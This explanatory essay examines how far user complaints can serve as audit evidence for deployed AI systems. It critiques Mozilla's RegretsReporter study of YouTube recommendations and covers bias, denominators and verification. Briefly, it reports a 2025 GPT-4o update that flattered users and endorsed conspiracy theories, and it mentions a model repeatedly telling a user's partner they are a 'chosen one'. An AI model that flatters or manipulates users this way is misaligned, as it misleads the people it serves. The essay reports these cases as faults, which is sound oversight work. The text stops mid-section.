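# User Reports as Evidence for Auditing Deployed AI: Lessons from Mozilla's RegretsReporter

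## What an audit needs and what a user report contains

A user report is a user's complaint that an AI system gave them a harmful or unwanted output, such as a chatbot telling them to stop taking their medicine or a video site repeatedly offering gore to their child. An audit is an examination of a system, by its maker or by outsiders, that produces claims other people can check. User reports could help auditors, who have little evidence about how systems behave in public use, because users run into outputs that no tester thought to look for. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried using reports this way from 2020 with RegretsReporter, a browser extension through which volunteers reported YouTube recommendations they regretted. It is harder to tell how much such reports can prove, because entirely sincere complaints can still give a badly wrong picture of the system.

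### Who audits, and why outsiders turn to users

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour. The auditor therefore needs a stated expectation to compare the system with, such as a law, a company's own policy or an advertised accuracy figure. By convention, a company carries out a first-party audit on its own product. A customer, or someone the customer hires, carries out a second-party audit, as when a city checks face-recognition software before buying it. A nominally independent body engaged for the job carries out a third-party audit. Journalists, academics and campaign groups are not auditors by this convention, although Raji and colleagues credit outsiders like them with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias and harm. These outsiders also depend most on user reports, which is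 a reason to include them in the definition.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires a yearly independent audit of any service that regulators designate as "very large" (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies select these auditors themselves. The requirement will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, though perhaps only in part. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled whether the designation covers the ordinary chat function, which can answer without searching the web.

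Outsiders not hired by a company get much less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI developers still rest on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In every other field that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from finance to nursing homes, auditors had some way to get confidential information.

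Social media data has also become scarcer. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Outside researchers can still open test accounts and send prompts to the system, but they cannot see what it does with other users. Those users can see what it does on their own accounts, and researchers can ask them about it without the company's permission.

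### What a report holds

Reports about AI systems have no standard form. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) lists what one might include. A report may describe a single exchange or a problem that built up over weeks (the paper's example is a model that keeps telling the reporter's partner that they are a "chosen one"). It may include a transcript and enough of the "state" to reproduce the problem. For a chatbot, state would mean whatever shaped the answer, including the earlier conversation, any stored memories of the user, the settings and the model version. The reporter may add their age or location, the time, how serious they think the problem was, and what the system should have done instead.

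All of this is optional, and much of it will be missing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that even some people who deliberately test AI systems leave out valid findings because writing them up is tedious, and that the write-ups vary widely in structure and detail. Reports from users filling in a web form are unlikely to be better.

It also matters who collects the reports. A company that receives a complaint about its own product can look up which version was running and how many people used it that day, while an outside group knows almost nothing beyond what the reporters sent. But the company can keep its findings to itself or ignore them. In both cases the reports are one-sided, because hardly anyone reports a session in which nothing went wrong.

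### Four claims an audit can make

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The audit could conclude that the fault exists, that it occurs at a particular rate, that it is more common in one group or setting than in another (in Spanish conversations than in English ones, for instance), or that something specific causes it, such as last month's update. These four claims need quite different evidence, but people often move from one to another without noticing.

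One case is enough to show that a fault exists, provided the auditor establishes that the case is genuine and counts as a fault under a stated standard. It does not matter whether the person who reported it was typical or how many others reported nothing. In April 2025, users posted examples of a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattering them and endorsing conspiracy theories. Dai and colleagues recount that OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand and withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. The posts were enough to show that the fault was real, but not what share of ChatGPT's conversations it affected.

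A claim about frequency needs a denominator, the total number of uses. It also needs some idea of how many harmful outputs went unreported and how many reports were mistaken. Medical researchers have long worked with reports that lack this information. The United States collects reports of illness after vaccination in a system called VAERS, and *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine*, an analysis of ten years of those reports, states that incidence rates cannot be calculated from them. An auditor with access to the company's logs could avoid the problem by checking a random sample of sessions, but most outsiders cannot do this.

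Comparing groups is easier in one respect. An auditor comparing Spanish and English speakers does not need to know how often users report a bad answer if there is good reason to think that both groups report equally often. The auditor still needs to know each group's total use, at least relative to the other's, and must justify the assumption of equal reporting. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) build formal tests on weaker assumptions about reporting rates, but they concede that the rates cannot be learned from the reports alone.

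Causes are the hardest thing to establish from user reports. Someone who falls ill after an injection might have fallen ill anyway, and someone to whom YouTube recommends a violent video may have spent the evening searching for violent videos. Ruling out such explanations requires a comparison in which only the suspected cause differs, ideally a randomized experiment. Auditors can still use reports to find possible causes to test.

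### Counting reports

Simple arithmetic shows the problem with frequencies and comparisons. Suppose people use a system for N sessions, where a session is one continuous period of use, such as a conversation. A share h of the sessions contains a harmful output. A user who encounters a harmful output reports it with probability p, the reporting rate. A user who encounters none may still send a report, with probability f, because they misunderstood the output, define harm differently from the auditor, or made the report up.

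There are then N × h harmful sessions, which produce N × h × p true reports, and N × (1 − h) harmless sessions, which produce N × (1 − h) × f false ones. Adding the two gives

expected reports = N × [h × p + (1 − h) × f]

where "expected" means the average over many repetitions; the count in any real month will scatter around it.

Two hypothetical systems have 10,000 sessions each, and we assume at first that nobody sends a false report, so f = 0. In system A, 1% of sessions are harmful and users report 5% of those, which makes 100 harmful sessions and 5 reports. In system B, only 0.5% of sessions are harmful, but users report 20% of those, which makes 50 harmful sessions and 10 reports. Judged by report counts, B looks twice as harmful as A, even though it has half as many harmful sessions. B's higher reporting rate could be due solely to a report button that is easier to find.

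Now let one harmless session in a thousand lead to a false report, so f = 0.1%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 50 |
| True reports | 5 | 10 |
| False reports | about 10 | about 10 |
| All reports | about 15 | about 20 |

System A has 9,900 harmless sessions, and users report one in 1,000 of them, which gives 9.9 false reports. These make up two thirds of all its reports. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even this low error rate produces more false reports than true ones. True reports would be in the majority at A only if f fell below about 0.05%, or one harmless session in 2,000.

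A larger sample would not correct the ranking. With a million sessions each and no false reports, A would collect 500 reports and B 1,000, and the wrong ranking would only look more reliable. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* distinguishes random error, which shrinks as a sample grows and shows up in the confidence interval, from systematic error, which does neither and is often overlooked.

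Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests that sometimes give wrong results. If r is the number of reports per session, the equation rearranges to h = (r − f) / (p − f), which they call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The raw rate was 5.3%, and the rate corrected for the test's errors was 2.4%.

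They could make that correction because another study had already checked the rapid test against a laboratory standard. To correct user reports in the same way, an auditor would need a setting in which the harmful sessions are known and one can count how many of the affected users complained. Without that check, the auditor can't separate the rate of harm from the rate of reporting. Five reports from 10,000 sessions, none of them false, fit a system that is harmful in 1% of sessions and has a reporting rate of 5%. They also fit a system that is harmful in 0.1% of sessions if half of the affected users complain, or one that is harmful in 10% if one affected user in 200 does.

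### Selection bias and reporting bias

Two separate things can go wrong with the people who send reports, and they enter the formula in different places.

Selection bias is error that arises because the people who take part differ from users as a whole. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of people who refer themselves to a study because they know they were exposed and suspect they have the disease. This bias affects h in the formula, since the share of harmful sessions among volunteers may differ from the share among all users.

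A sample of volunteers can overstate a problem or understate it. People who volunteer for health studies are often healthier than those who decline, according to *Evaluating selection bias in a population-based cohort study with low baseline participation*. But *Impact of Two Different Recruitment Procedures (Random vs. Volunteer Selection)*, a study of COVID-19 antibodies, found more signs of past infection among volunteers than in a random sample. Someone who installs a tool for reporting bad videos may see more of them than most people do, or may be a careful viewer who sees fewer. The volunteers' own data usually can't show which is true, so the auditor also needs some information about people who did not volunteer.

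Reporting bias occurs when participants report some harmful experiences and not others, and it affects p. The Tdap vaccine analysis notes that illnesses in adolescents and pregnant women are more likely to be reported to VAERS because people monitor those groups more closely. Chatbot users would probably report a lurid answer more often than a slightly wrong tax figure. If users never realise that the figure is wrong, p for that kind of harm is zero, and it won't appear in the reports however many people take part. Recruiting a representative panel would address selection bias but not reporting bias.

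### Checking a video and checking a conversation

Verification means checking that a reported output is authentic, complete, repeatable where that matters, and harmful by a stated standard. It reduces f in the formula. An auditor who checks every report carefully can discard the false ones, which may be enough to support a claim that a fault exists. But verification doesn't account for harmful sessions that nobody reported. If an auditor removed every false report about systems A and B, B would still have ten reports and A would have five.

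How feasible it is to check a report depends heavily on what the user reported. A YouTube video has a public address, so anyone can watch the whole video and compare it with the site's rules, even months later, provided nobody has taken it down. Two people who disagree about whether it is harmful are at least judging the same video. The address does not prove that YouTube recommended the video to the person who reported it, so that needs a separate record.

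A chatbot's answer has no such address. The model generates it once, in private, and the answer depends on the conversation before it. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, contrasts this with a recommender, software that chooses which videos or other items to show a user next. A recommender selects from a fixed stock, so an outsider can feed it the same inputs again and list what comes out. In a generative system that adapts to its user, the user's history changes the whole range of possible outputs. Cha objects that the usual audits run on accounts with no memory of earlier exchanges, and so can miss harms that appear only after long use.

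This weakens each of the checks. If an auditor enters the reported question and gets a harmless reply, that is poor evidence against the report, because the auditor lacks the user's history and the model may answer differently each time. Anyone can edit a pasted transcript. A genuine screenshot may omit an earlier message in which the user asked the model to play a villain. The judgment of harm is also less secure. Cha argues that two people from the same demographic group can read one ambiguous reply quite differently, and what the exchange meant to the user may depend on weeks of context that no one else has seen.

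The law gives auditors limited help so far. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Digital Services Act will give researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right does not cover private conversations. Unless the company opens its logs, the user's copy of a conversation may be the only record an outside auditor sees.

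## How RegretsReporter collected its reports

Before building the extension, Mozilla asked people for stories about YouTube recommendations that had led them somewhere bizarre or dangerous, and let them decide what counted. It emailed the request to its newsletter subscribers and posted it on Twitter on 10 September 2019. Over two weeks it received hundreds of replies in five languages, and it published 28 of them in October. One person had watched a video about Vikings and then got recommendations for white supremacist material. According to Mozilla's *About YouTube Regrets*, the staff could not verify the stories and used their own judgment about which to include.

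Mozilla said it had picked the "most representative and alarming" replies, but the most alarming replies are unlikely to be representative. It also conceded that they were "anecdotes, not rigorous data". The number of replies also meant little, because nobody knew how many people had seen the appeal or how much YouTube they watched. Mozilla has been inconsistent about that number. *YouTube Regrets Reporter*, its entry for the Shorty Awards, a social media prize, puts the number at more than 2,500.

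Mozilla was asking YouTube for better evidence during the same months. It wrote to the company in August 2019 and met its representatives in September. It wanted independent researchers to have data such as how often YouTube recommended each video. It also wanted outsiders to check YouTube's claim that it had halved US recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking the site's rules. Mozilla later wrote that YouTube had acknowledged the problem and described its efforts to fix it, but had not released the data.

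YouTube still had not done so a year later, when Mozilla turned to users again. Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension for Firefox and Chrome, to a test group in July 2020 and to the public in September. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla needs your help to expose YouTube’s recommendation algorithm* (2020), YouTube objected that "it's hard to draw broad conclusions from anecdotal examples". That was a fair criticism of the 2019 stories. The extension partly addressed it by recording how volunteers reached the videos they reported and counting the videos they watched but did not report.

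### Recruiting the volunteers

Mozilla promoted the extension to its own supporters and through partner organisations. It also bought advertisements on Twitter, on YouTube and on a network that specialises in reaching marginalised communities. All the advertisements went to desktop users, because the extension did not work on phones. The campaign asked people whether their recommendations were "sometimes lies? Conspiracy theories? Or just weird as hell?" This pitch probably appealed most to people who were already annoyed with YouTube, and it may also have given them an idea of what to report.

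Ashley Boyd, who ran Mozilla's advocacy work, asked volunteers to use YouTube as usual and not to seek out bad videos. Mozilla had no obvious way to tell whether they complied. In its description of the data it later released, Mozilla warns that participants knew about the data collection and may have behaved differently as a result. It also notes that the extension's buttons and forms were only in English, although Mozilla advertised the study in six languages.

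### One report, step by step

One volunteer, who mostly watched wilderness survival videos, reported a video that made an unfounded claim of voter fraud against the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar. To send a report like this, a volunteer first had to open the video. The extension put a frowning-face icon in the browser bar, and VentureBeat found that it worked only while a YouTube video was on screen. A volunteer who scrolled past a repellent title in the recommendations could not report it.

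Clicking the icon opened a form in which every field was optional. The volunteer could say what was wrong with the video by choosing a category or writing a reason. The categories included "It was untrue", "It was offensive" and "It was bizarre", according to Tubefilter's *Mozilla Is Trying To Dissect YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2020). The volunteer could also rate the severity and add a comment.

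The volunteer then decided whether to include a "trail" of the pages that had led to the video. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), which reports the study's results, a trail included at most the last five YouTube pages from the previous five hours. Volunteers could delete items from the trail before sending it, which protected their privacy but meant that a trail might have gaps.

When a volunteer sent a report, the extension added the video's link, title, description and view count. It also added the "entry point", which showed whether the volunteer had arrived from a recommendation, a search or somewhere else. Mozilla inferred the volunteer's country from their internet address, which can give the wrong answer, for instance when someone uses a VPN. Mozilla filed the report under a random ID instead of the volunteer's YouTube account name.

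The entry point matters most for verification because it gave Mozilla a record of the recommendation that did not depend on the volunteer's memory. That record did not prevent someone from opening a harmless recommended video and reporting it as a joke, and Mozilla says it did not systematically filter out inauthentic use.

The five-page trail was much weaker evidence. The volunteer with the survival videos commented that YouTube kept recommending extreme right-wing channels. The trail could show what this person had watched just before the Omar video, but it couldn't confirm a pattern that had built up over weeks. It also couldn't explain the pattern, since YouTube's recommendations draw on much older viewing. When VentureBeat raised this limitation, Brandi Geurkink of Mozilla replied that many of the research questions did not require a full viewing history.

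### Counting the people who reported nothing

The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, whether or not that volunteer ever reported anything. It did not record which videos they were or exactly when the volunteer watched them. Mozilla used these counts to calculate its regret rate, the number of reported videos per 10,000 videos watched.

Unlike an ordinary complaints inbox, RegretsReporter also recorded how many videos its volunteers watched. Suppose it received 20 reports from each of two countries, and volunteers watched 10,000 videos in the first country and 40,000 in the second. An inbox would contain the same number of complaints from each country, but the regret rate in the first is 20 per 10,000 videos, four times the second country's rate of 5 per 10,000.

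Mozilla therefore knew how many videos its volunteers watched on desktop computers, a denominator that most collections of complaints lack. But it did not know what share of the regrettable videos they reported, so it could not use the regret rate to tell how common those videos were.

The numbers fell steeply from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Number | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| People who installed the extension | 37,380, in 190 countries | |
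| People who sent at least one report | 1,662 | 4.4% of those who installed it |
| Reports | 3,362, from 91 countries | about 2 per person who reported |
| Reports that research assistants assessed | 1,141 | 33.9% of reports |

More than 95% of the people who installed the extension never reported a video. Some presumably saw nothing they regretted. Others must have forgotten about the extension or decided that the form was too much trouble. The two groups look identical in the data, but only the first group's viewing belongs in the denominator of the regret rate, because those people would have reported a bad video. Including the second group's viewing artificially lowers the rate.

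### Two rules that changed the rates

To account for forgetful volunteers, Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing 56 days after their last report, or 56 days after installation if they had never sent one. If they later sent a report, Mozilla restored all of their viewing to the count.

The rule can more than triple the measured rate of reports even when volunteers' experience of YouTube stays the same. Suppose ten volunteers each watch ten videos a day for 200 days. One sends a single report on day 10, and the others send none. Without the rule, there is one report in 20,000 videos, or 0.5 per 10,000. With the rule, only 560 videos count for each of the nine volunteers who sent no report, and 660 count for the one who did. That makes one report in 5,700 videos, or about 1.8 per 10,000.

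The rule removes viewing but no reports, so it can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Mozilla justified the limit by saying that 91% of the people who reported did so within 56 days of installing the extension. That is consistent with volunteers losing interest, and some cut-off is reasonable, but the rule also discards the later viewing of attentive people who went two months without seeing anything to regret. Mozilla did not publish the rates without the rule, so readers can't tell how much difference it made.

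Under the second rule, Mozilla left two volunteers out of the analysis, who had sent 231 and 109 reports, because it judged that they had used the extension differently from everyone else. The next most active volunteers had sent 65, 53 and 37.

One person can badly distort a small sample. If 100 volunteers watch 1,000 videos each, and 99 of them send one report each while the last sends 100, the rate is 199 in 100,000, or 19.9 per 10,000. Without the last volunteer, it is 99 in 99,000, or 10 per 10,000. Leaving out extreme cases is common practice, and in this study it probably lowered the overall rate. But where to draw the line between 109 reports and 65 was a matter of judgment, and Mozilla does not say whether it thought the two excluded volunteers were pranksters or just unusually diligent.

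It is also unclear whether the published total of 3,362 reports includes the two volunteers' 340 reports. If it does, the analysis used 3,022 reports from 1,660 people; otherwise, volunteers sent 3,702 in all. The public dataset lists 4,760 reports for this first study, and Mozilla does not explain the difference. Some of the extra reports may have arrived after the analysis cut-off of 31 May 2021, because the extension kept collecting them. Each report in the dataset is dated, so counting those up to the cut-off might resolve this. A count of 3,702 would suggest that Mozilla had already subtracted the 340 reports from its total, and 3,362 would suggest that it had not.

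### How research assistants judged the videos

Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, so a report showed only that one person had disliked a video enough to complain. Mozilla needed other people to watch the videos to find out how many were harmful by a stated standard.

A working group of experts in online harms, freedom of expression and technology policy spent three months watching reported videos and developing a system to classify them. The group based this system on YouTube's Community Guidelines, the rules for what people may post on the site. This was a sensible choice for an audit because YouTube could hardly object to the use of its own rules. Then 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter worked through 1,141 reports between 7 and 15 June 2021.

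The assistants judged whether a video should be on YouTube and whether YouTube should recommend it. If either answer was no, they chose the guideline they thought the video might violate. They also noted the video's main language, whether it was about the pandemic and, where the volunteer had sent a trail, whether it seemed related to what came before.

The guidelines are a better standard for the first question than for the second, because they set out only what YouTube prohibits. YouTube also limits recommendations of borderline videos that it allows to stay up, but Mozilla complains that the company has never published its definition of "borderline". The assistants therefore had to rely more on their own opinions when they judged whether YouTube should recommend a video. Mozilla acknowledges that the assistants were not experts in identifying misinformation or illegal content and that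 their answers were subjective.

Researchers can measure how subjective such answers are by having two people assess the same videos separately and counting how often they agree. Mozilla did not report an agreement rate or whether more than one assistant watched each video. If two careful assistants would often have disagreed, the share of videos judged to be ones that "should not be on YouTube" depends partly on who watched them.

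Mozilla also does not explain how it chose the 1,141 reports from the full set. If it chose the third that was easiest to assess, those reports might not represent the rest. Some of the worst videos may have been impossible to assess. By 1 June, a week before the assistants started, YouTube had taken down 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported. The extension saved a video's title and description but not the video itself. Unless Mozilla had other copies, the assistants could not watch these 189, and their results would understate how often volunteers had reported videos that broke the rules.

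### What Mozilla said the data could answer

Mozilla began with eight research questions and reported that it could answer five. These covered which videos people reported, what categories those videos fell into, how reports varied by country, how often people reported videos they had reached by different routes, and what the videos and the viewing that preceded them were like.

Mozilla could not establish whether there were patterns in the frequency or severity of regrettable videos, whether particular viewing habits led people to them, or whether volunteers reported more or less often after their first report. The question about viewing habits had been one of the project's main selling points at its launch. Geurkink had given VentureBeat the other two as examples of questions that could be answered without a full viewing history. Mozilla does not say why it could not answer the three questions.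 Volunteers who submitted reports averaged two each, which was probably too few to show how anyone's behaviour changed.

Mozilla acknowledged four limitations: selection bias, reporting bias, the possibility that volunteers might mean different things by "regret", and the study's observational design, which meant it could not show why YouTube had recommended a particular video to a particular person. These limitations are serious, and Mozilla did not estimate the size of any of them.

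It also disclosed that Google, which owns YouTube, is the default search engine in Firefox in many parts of the world. There is little sign that this relationship led Mozilla to go easy on YouTube. The campaign itself is a more likely source of bias. Mozilla's prize entry says the goal was to attract attention from the media and policymakers that would help put pressure on YouTube. An organisation with that goal can still do honest research, but outsiders have more reason to check its choices.

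### What became of the extension

In December 2021 Mozilla rebuilt RegretsReporter around a button for rejecting recommendations, as it announced in *Browser extension investigates whether people receive unwanted recommendations, even after opting out*. Mozilla used the new version for the experiment it published in September 2022. More than 60,000 people installed the extension at some point, according to Mozilla's *RegretsReporter Dataset*. Geurkink, by then a senior fellow at Mozilla, described projects like RegretsReporter as "very resource-intensive" and out of reach for researchers with small budgets.

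Mozilla stopped developing the extension soon after the experiment. Its page in the Firefox add-on store was still up in 2026 but listed the last update as December 2022. One user who reviewed it there in 2026 called it broken.

Anyone can still freely reuse the public dataset. For the first study, it gives the date and country of each report, along with the video's address, title, description, view count and posting date. Other researchers can watch the videos that are still online and judge them again. They cannot recalculate any regret rates, because the dataset leaves out how many videos the volunteers watched. It also leaves out the entry points and anything that would link several reports to one person, so nobody can use it to test how the two cleaning rules affected the results.

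## What the 2021 findings do and do not show

Mozilla published its results in July 2021. On its public findings page, it called the YouTube regrets its volunteers had reported "primarily a result of the recommendation algorithm", and it titled one chapter of its report "The algorithm is the problem". But in the methodology chapter, Mozilla admitted that it could not confidently explain why YouTube had recommended any particular video. The data support some of Mozilla's conclusions much better than others.

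### The videos that the assistants judged unfit

The research assistants in Exeter judged that 12.2% of the reported videos they assessed (about 139 of 1,141) either should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended by it. Mozilla did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how many the assistants thought should not be on YouTube at all.

Mozilla gives the 12.2% a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 14.2%. Such an interval accounts for chance variation between random samples. If Mozilla had repeatedly drawn 1,141 reports at random from a very large pool, about 95% of the resulting intervals would have contained the pool's true share. The standard formula uses only the share and the sample size. The square root of 0.122 × 0.878 / 1,141 is just under one percentage point, and going about two points either side of 12.2% gives roughly Mozilla's range.

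That formula doesn't account for how Mozilla chose the reports or how well the assistants judged them. If the assistants had to skip another 60 reports because the videos had disappeared, and all 60 videos had broken the rules, including them would raise the share to 199 in 1,201, or 16.6%, well outside the interval. A stricter group of assistants could have changed the result by just as much.

The other 88% are harder to interpret. If harm in the audit means breaking YouTube's rules as the assistants understood them, these were all false reports. Some of the videos were probably just odd or irritating. Volunteers' comments show that they disliked getting videos that went against their beliefs. The assistants, who were not experts on misinformation, may also have missed some false claims.

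In other cases the harm may depend on who is watching. In 2019 a parent told Mozilla that their ten-year-old daughter had looked for dance videos, found videos promoting extreme dieting and begun to restrict her eating and drinking. An assistant who watched one of those videos might not have objected to it. Mozilla argued that bad experiences often come from what YouTube shows someone over time, which is hard to see in a single video. That is a good reason to let volunteers decide what to report, but it also means nobody can treat the 3,362 reports as 3,362 harmful videos.

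Many readers misunderstood what the volunteers had reported. Mozilla's summary lists misinformation, violent or graphic content, hate speech and spam as the most frequent categories of regret, but the assistants assigned these categories, and only to the videos they judged unfit. Misinformation, including false claims about COVID-19, made up about a third of those videos, or roughly 4% of all the videos they assessed. Tubefilter (2021) nevertheless reported that misinformation was the volunteers' most frequent reason for regret. The volunteers' own choices on the report form would have been better evidence of their reasons, but Mozilla did not tally them in its report.

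### Why the 71% proves little

Recommendations accounted for 71% of the reports, and Mozilla called them "disproportionately responsible" for regrets. But as the technology journalist Casey Newton pointed out, in a comment reported by Tubefilter, recommendations also account for most of the time people spend watching YouTube. They would therefore produce most of the regrets even if they were no worse than anything else. On the first page of its summary, Mozilla itself had put recommendations at 70% of watch time, based on a YouTube executive's remark in 2018.

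Suppose people watch 10,000 videos, 7,000 from recommendations and 3,000 from elsewhere, and report one in every 1,000 of each. Recommended videos then account for seven of the ten reports, or 70%, although they are no worse than the others. They could account for most of the reports even if they were better. If people reported the other videos 50% more often, there would be 4.5 reports about those on average, and recommended videos would still account for 61% of the total.

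The 70% figure is also a poor benchmark because it describes viewing time in or before 2018, whereas Mozilla counted videos that its volunteers watched on desktop computers in 2020 and 2021. A person might watch ten short recommended clips in less time than one long lecture found through search. Mozilla blurred this difference in its newsletter by writing that recommendations drive 70% of "views". The near match between 71% and 70% shows that 71% alone is no evidence against YouTube's recommendations, but they could still be worse than other routes to a video. Testing this requires dividing the number of reports for each route by the number of videos that volunteers watched through it.

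### Recommended videos and searched-for videos

Because the extension counted the videos volunteers watched, Mozilla could calculate how often they reported them. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla describes the rate for recommended videos as 40% higher, but it is about 45% higher (13.9 / 9.6 ≈ 1.45). Rounding in the two rates is too small to explain the difference, so Mozilla may have rounded the result down.

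This is much better evidence than the 71% figure. Most volunteers presumably used both recommendations and search, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of viewing by the same people, and selection bias is less of a worry than in a comparison between countries. The gap is fairly modest, though. If volunteers had reported videos they found by any route other than recommendations at the same rate as those they searched for, recommendations would have accounted for about 63% of the videos they watched and 71% of those they reported.

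Reporting bias is a bigger worry. Hackett (2021), in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, thought it unsurprising that people were less likely to regret videos they had searched for. They may choose better for themselves than YouTube does, in which case the gap reflects a real difference in what they watched. But they may also be less willing to report a bad video if they had searched for it. Mozilla had recruited them with advertisements about strange recommendations, so some may have thought it didn't want reports of bad search results.

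A difference in volunteers' willingness to report could explain the entire gap between recommended and searched-for videos. The share of regrettable videos could be the same for both, say 100 of every 10,000. If volunteers then reported 13.9% of the regrettable recommended videos and 9.6% of the regrettable searched-for ones, Mozilla would get exactly the rates it published.

The assistants' judgments could have been used to partly check whether volunteers complained more readily about recommended videos. If volunteers did, many of the extra complaints would probably have been about milder videos, so the assistants would have found a smaller share of unfit videos among the recommended regrets than among the searched-for ones. Mozilla had the data for this comparison but did not publish it.

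Comparing complaint rates for recommendations and searches doesn't establish that recommendations expose people to more harmful videos. It also can't isolate the effect of "the algorithm", because YouTube's software picks the search results too. Mozilla can fairly reply that the higher rate of complaints about recommendations is still a failure to satisfy users, even if every video was harmless, because YouTube has said it wants to suggest videos "that people actually want to watch".

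### The gap between countries

Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos they watched (confidence interval 16.8 to 18.3), compared with 11.0 (10.4 to 11.7) in countries where it is. Mozilla concluded that "non-English speakers are hit the hardest".

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The intervals look too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be if every report were independent, but one volunteer could send dozens. Even so, intervals three times as wide would not overlap.

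Mozilla's explanation is that YouTube polices other languages less well than English. It notes that software for detecting rule-breaking videos has to be trained separately for each language, and that many companies concentrate on English. YouTube also introduced its measures against borderline videos first in the United States and other English-speaking countries. Mozilla also cites outside evidence, including a report by EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation. The group found that *Hold-Up*, a French COVID-19 conspiracy film, was still on YouTube more than six months after its release, with millions of views.

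This evidence makes weaker enforcement plausible, but Mozilla conceded that "cultural differences around reporting or internet usage" might also explain the gap. If volunteers in the non-English group were about 60% more likely to report a regrettable video when they saw one, that alone would account for the whole gap.

The volunteers in the two groups may also have differed. The extension's forms were in English, which would have excluded many Brazilians but hardly any Americans. The Brazilians who took part anyway may have been unusually committed to the project. If press coverage in English led more people to install the extension out of curiosity and then forget it, their viewing would have lowered the rate in English-speaking countries for up to 56 days each. Mozilla did not publish enough about the volunteers to test either possibility.

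The headline also refers to speakers, but Mozilla classified volunteers by country, using the main language the CIA World Factbook listed for each one. A volunteer in Germany who watched only English videos would have counted towards the non-English rate, and a Spanish speaker in Texas would have counted towards the English rate.

Report rates also don't divide clearly by language. Brazil, Germany and France each had more than 20 reports per 10,000 videos, and the United States was the only mainly English-speaking country among the 14 with the highest rates. But nine of the 14 countries with the lowest rates in Mozilla's chart also had a main language other than English, so poor enforcement outside English can't be the whole explanation.

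Mozilla did make one comparison by the language of the video. Among the videos that the assistants judged unfit, 14% of those in English were about the pandemic, compared with 36% of those in other languages. This comparison avoids one problem with the country rates. If people in one country report everything more readily, they will send more reports on every subject, and the pandemic's share will stay the same.

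Those percentages must be based on few videos, however, because the assistants judged only about 139 videos unfit in total. Mozilla did not publish how many of these were in English. If 100 were, each percentage would represent 14 videos. A higher share also may not mean more pandemic misinformation, since there could be fewer unfit videos of other kinds.

### The videos that disappeared

By 1 June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported were no longer on YouTube. Mozilla used this to argue that YouTube recommends videos that break its own rules. This is Mozilla's firmest finding because the extension had recorded that the volunteers reached these videos through recommendations, and anyone with the addresses could confirm that the videos were gone. In some cases YouTube said the video had violated its Community Guidelines, so the company itself had judged the video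 unacceptable.

One such case is enough to show that YouTube recommended a video it later found to be against its rules, and Mozilla found several.

Mozilla could not show that all 189 missing videos had broken YouTube's Community Guidelines, and it did not publish how many had. For nearly 40% of them, or up to about 75, YouTube displayed only the words "video unavailable". Some of the others may have infringed copyright, and some uploaders may have deleted their own videos or made them private. Tubefilter overstated the finding when it wrote that YouTube had removed all 189 for breaking the guidelines or infringing copyright.

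YouTube also sometimes tightens its rules, so a video it removed may have complied with the rules when YouTube recommended it. To show that the recommendation was a mistake by YouTube's standards, an auditor would need to know which rule the video broke and when that rule took effect.

It is also hard to tell whether 189 missing videos is a lot. Mozilla puts them at around 9% of the recommended regrets, but videos disappear from YouTube for many reasons. The obvious comparison was with the trail videos, which volunteers had watched shortly before the ones they reported. The 9% would be striking if 1% of the trail videos had disappeared over a similar period, but would mean very little if 8% had. Mozilla used the trail videos to compare view counts but did not publish how many had disappeared.

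A video that stayed online was not necessarily acceptable, since YouTube may not have noticed it or may have been slow to act. *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026) describes a channel with material that may break the Community Guidelines and German law. The channel was still online and showing advertisements in September 2026. The count of deleted videos therefore misses some that broke the rules, and it also includes some that did not.

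Mozilla added that the missing videos had collected 160 million views by the time volunteers reported them, an average of 760,000 each. Those figures imply about 210 videos, not 189. Mozilla may have counted a video twice when two volunteers reported it. It acknowledged that it could not tell how many of the views came from recommendations.

### Popular videos and unrelated ones

Two more of Mozilla's findings lack a fair comparison. The first is that reported videos were unusually popular, with a median of 5,794 views per day on YouTube, against 3,312 for the trail videos. Mozilla puts the difference at 70%, but these medians differ by 75%.

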